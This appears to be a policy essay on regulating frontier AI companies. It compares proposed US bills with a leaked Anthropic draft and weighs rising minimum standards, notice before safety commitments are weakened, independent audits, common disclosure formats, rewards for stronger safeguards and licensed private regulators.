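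Three bills in Congress would go further than SB 53. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

| Proposal | Who tests models | Standard a model must meet | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
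|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by the government | Commerce Secretary blocks it | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before release | Regulator refuses approval | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Regulator blocks it | Remain |
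| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | None, and Commerce could not set one | Commerce persuades a federal court | Frontier AI laws overridden |

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no AI bill had reached the House floor, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

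Critics of detailed laws argue that legislators can't write good standards for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a possible strength. Anthropic's experience supports this view, since a law passed in 2023 might have required quick biology tests that are no longer adequate for the company's models.

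Legislators can reduce this problem by fixing the result they want in the statute and letting an agency update the tests. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but points to accounting, where a nonprofit with technical expertise writes the rules and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A weak law can also be too rigid. Only Congress could have raised the standard in Anthropic's draft, which gave Commerce no power to do so and overrode state laws on frontier AI. After criticism, an Anthropic executive said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

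Even an agency may be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

### A minimum that rises with good practice

Any fixed standard eventually falls behind what the best companies do. A law can instead tie the minimum to good practice and raise it at intervals. Japan has done this for appliances and cars since 1999 in its Top Runner programme. Officials find the most energy-efficient product on the market and set a target near that level. Several years later, the average efficiency of the products each manufacturer sells must meet the target.

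Companies have generally met the targets. Japan's trade ministry reported that refrigerators became about 55 percent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the roughly 30 percent it had expected. Some of that improvement would have happened without the programme, and a refrigerator's electricity use is easy to measure. Still, the method suits an industry whose companies are slow to copy each other's best ideas, and the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to safety frameworks suggest that this is true of AI developers.

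Leading developers may hold back if they expect any improvement they make to become compulsory. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 2 units a year and earns it goodwill worth 3 units a year while no rival has it. Over five years, the developer gains 5 units. If the law requires every developer to adopt the safeguard after two years, the goodwill stops but the cost continues. The developer then earns 6 units, spends 10 and loses 4, so it would do better not to reveal the idea.

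Regulators can respond by waiting before they require the safeguard. If they wait four years, the developer earns 12 and spends 10, so it makes a profit. But a four-year delay has a clear drawback in AI, because it is longer than frontier safety frameworks have existed. Regulators could also base the minimum on the median company, so that a leading company can't raise its own minimum by improving further. But then several careless companies could keep the standard low by refusing to improve.

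Some leaders may want the minimum to rise because, as in Denicolò's theory, it would burden their rivals more than themselves. In the example, an advantage over rivals worth 1.5 a year for the last three years would turn the loss of 4 into a gain of 0.5. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that the prospect of a law doesn't always deter a leader, though this was a mild test because the company already had a framework.

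### Notice before a promise weakens

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. A stricter law could require the company to publish the new text and its reasons 60 days before weakening the framework, but let it strengthen a promise immediately. This would stop a company from dropping a safeguard as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards in question or wait. Notice also gives outsiders time to find mistakes. Anthropic clarified its new policy on pauses in April 2026 after readers found it confusing. If it had published a draft, it could have done this before the policy took effect.

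A company that can't quickly change a bad rule of its own may write fewer rules. It may also have a good reason to hurry, for example if a required safeguard turns out to create a security hole. A regulator could grant exceptions for such emergencies. For other changes, a notice period only imposes a delay, and a company that plans ahead can give notice while it is still training the model.

For the same reason, requiring notice does little to stop a company from weakening a commitment if it plans the change well in advance. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any of its models required a pause, so a 60-day wait would probably only have delayed the change. None of the accord's four points requires even this much, so a company could adopt internal standards in January and loosen them in February.

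### Independent audit

Audits address a different problem, that companies judge their own compliance. An outsider inspects the company's records and systems and reports whether it did what it promised. As Gallagher argues, this is of little use if the company promised little. She expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its legal framework would probably pass the company, because she thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

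The accord's auditors will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," but each company decides how its own controls are meant to operate. A developer could plan to monitor only a tenth of its agents' activity, do so, and pass. The chemical industry's audits also checked systems rather than results, and they had no discernible effect on emissions.

Auditors also tend to please whoever hires them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that under Anthropic's draft bill they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." A field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, supports this worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal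 limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment suggests that a reasonable solution is to change who picks and pays the auditor, which the accord leaves to the company. Gujarat's factories also had a legal limit and a regulator that could punish them. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly thinks that outside testing of AI also needs common measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find, and ways to tell others about a failed test.

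Musk has suggested that leading developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skill and no reason to be lenient. But they have reasons to exaggerate faults or learn a competitor's secrets, so a neutral party would have to settle disputes.

### Disclosure in a common format

Suppose two developers each report that their model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests. One tested its model with blunt questions, while the other hired experts who spent a week looking for ways around the safeguards. The second result is far more reassuring, but a customer who sees only the percentages can't tell the results apart. A uniform disclosure rule would require both companies to run the same test and report how much time and access the testers had.

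Requiring every company to disclose its models' disturbing behaviour would restore some of the reward for doing more than the minimum. It would also remove the penalty for candour, because a company's rivals could no longer stay silent about their own models. Toxic release figures are an encouraging precedent, since they led Monsanto to promise cuts that no law required.

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the 2023 White House pledges. Each commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Each commitment should also suit the company's role, since some signers of the promise to protect model weights hardly developed models. Companies should publish what they did, for example six months later.

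The 2026 accord repeats some of the same mistakes. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same four points as OpenAI. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the "critical areas" the companies must monitor remain undefined. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never see their findings. A public report six months after the signing would be due on 29 March 2027, but the companies have not promised one.

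If all companies take the same test, they will train their models to pass it, and detailed results can help attackers. An outside body could limit both problems by running the tests itself, changing the questions often and publishing scores without the questions. Companies would still neglect whatever the test left out, so its results work better as a minimum for disclosure than as a complete account of safety.

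### Rewards for companies that do more

Governments can also reward companies that exceed the minimum requirements. They could inspect these companies less often, prefer them when buying software, or protect them from some lawsuits. These rewards address the problem that customers rarely pay for safeguards that protect other people.

The best-known American attempt is the National Environmental Performance Track, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 2000 to 2009. A plant could join if it had a good record of complying with the law and an environmental management system, and promised further improvements. In return, the EPA gave it public recognition, a low priority for routine inspections and somewhat less paperwork.

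In 2007, the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members of Performance Track and found that only two had met all of their improvement commitments. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found little basis for the EPA's claim that the programme had attracted the best environmental performers. Members stood out more for their interest in dealing with government and local communities. The programme seems to have rewarded plants that liked recognition, which would be a serious flaw in an industry where companies already have strong reasons to look careful.

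Lighter inspection is probably the worst reward for frontier AI companies that exceed the rules. A company with a good record can still lose control of its next model, and fewer inspections make that harder to notice. The US workplace safety agency runs a similar programme, which exempts members from routine inspections. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that some workplaces had stayed in the programme after fatal accidents.

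Protecting developers from lawsuits can also reduce their incentive to add safeguards. Suppose a developer faces a 2 percent chance of having to pay 500 for harm it causes, an expected loss of 10. A safeguard that costs 4 and halves the risk saves it 5, so it buys the safeguard. If a certificate for good practice protects the developer from all claims, the safeguard saves it nothing, and it has no financial reason to buy one. A law could instead let courts treat the certificate as evidence of care that a victim could rebut.

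Giving these companies preference in government purchasing avoids these problems, but it depends on what officials want to buy. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because its limits on military use were stricter than the law. A purchasing rule that named the safeguards it rewarded would give companies more certainty than general goodwill. Supporters of rewards can fairly reply that Performance Track failed partly because the EPA rewarded promises and management systems. An AI programme could reward only results that outsiders had verified, and withdraw the reward when a company fell short.

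### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. In Gallagher's summary, the government decides what results it wants, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. It licenses and supervises private bodies, which compete to develop the technical methods for achieving those results. In the full proposal, each developer has to buy oversight from one of these bodies.

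Private regulators are meant to address the government's lack of expertise. They could pay for scarce specialists and change their methods without waiting for a new law. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills move toward this approach by relying on independent verification organisations.

AI companies are planning something similar, but without the government's role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. It is based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The SEC supervises FINRA, but nobody in government would supervise the new authority. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but gave up when a draft executive order failed to win enough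 support in the administration. They have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

Meta is not part of the plan for a standards body, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). A body that covers three developers could still raise standards among them. But if its rules were expensive to follow, members would have a reason to leave, the same one that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment.

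Another risk is that developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. There are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator might have only five clients, and would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark would let the government withdraw the licence of a regulator that gets poor results. That works if officials can measure the results. They can count how often a model gives dangerous help in a test, but they can't count the catastrophes a regulator has prevented. For the worst risks, the government would need enough expertise to check the regulators' methods, although private regulation was meant to spare it from needing that expertise.

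### Should companies keep writing the rules?

The case for flexible, company-written rules is reasonable. Developers know their systems best, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers well. If every company must use the same method, the industry learns less about which methods work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the White House accord for broadly similar reasons. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. Anthropic's six-week training delay also shows that a company can take an expensive precaution that no rule requires.

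Others think only binding limits on every developer can work. In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to let the government set enforceable standards, require independent audits and let states go further. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's pause commitment failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The two-developer game supports her argument, at least for cheap safeguards, and more pledges without penalties would not change the incentives. In December, several developers signed another such pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

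The two sides are partly describing different safeguards. Other industries have known for decades how to implement some of them, such as reporting incidents promptly or giving an internal auditor real independence. Companies leave these out mainly because they are expensive or awkward, and flexible rules give them an excuse to wait, so a binding minimum makes most sense here. A law could easily require the wrong method for other safeguards, such as testing whether a model would hide its abilities. For these, it seems better to let companies choose the method but make them disclose it in a comparable form and give notice before they weaken it.

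This division does not resolve the hardest case, security against state-backed hackers, which is very expensive and technically uncertain. A binding American rule could remove the fear of losing ground to American rivals, but it would not bind a Chinese developer with no business in the United States. That is a reason for international limits, which 21 countries and the EU called for in September, but a weaker reason to oppose national ones, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and worry about each other at least as much as about Chinese developers.
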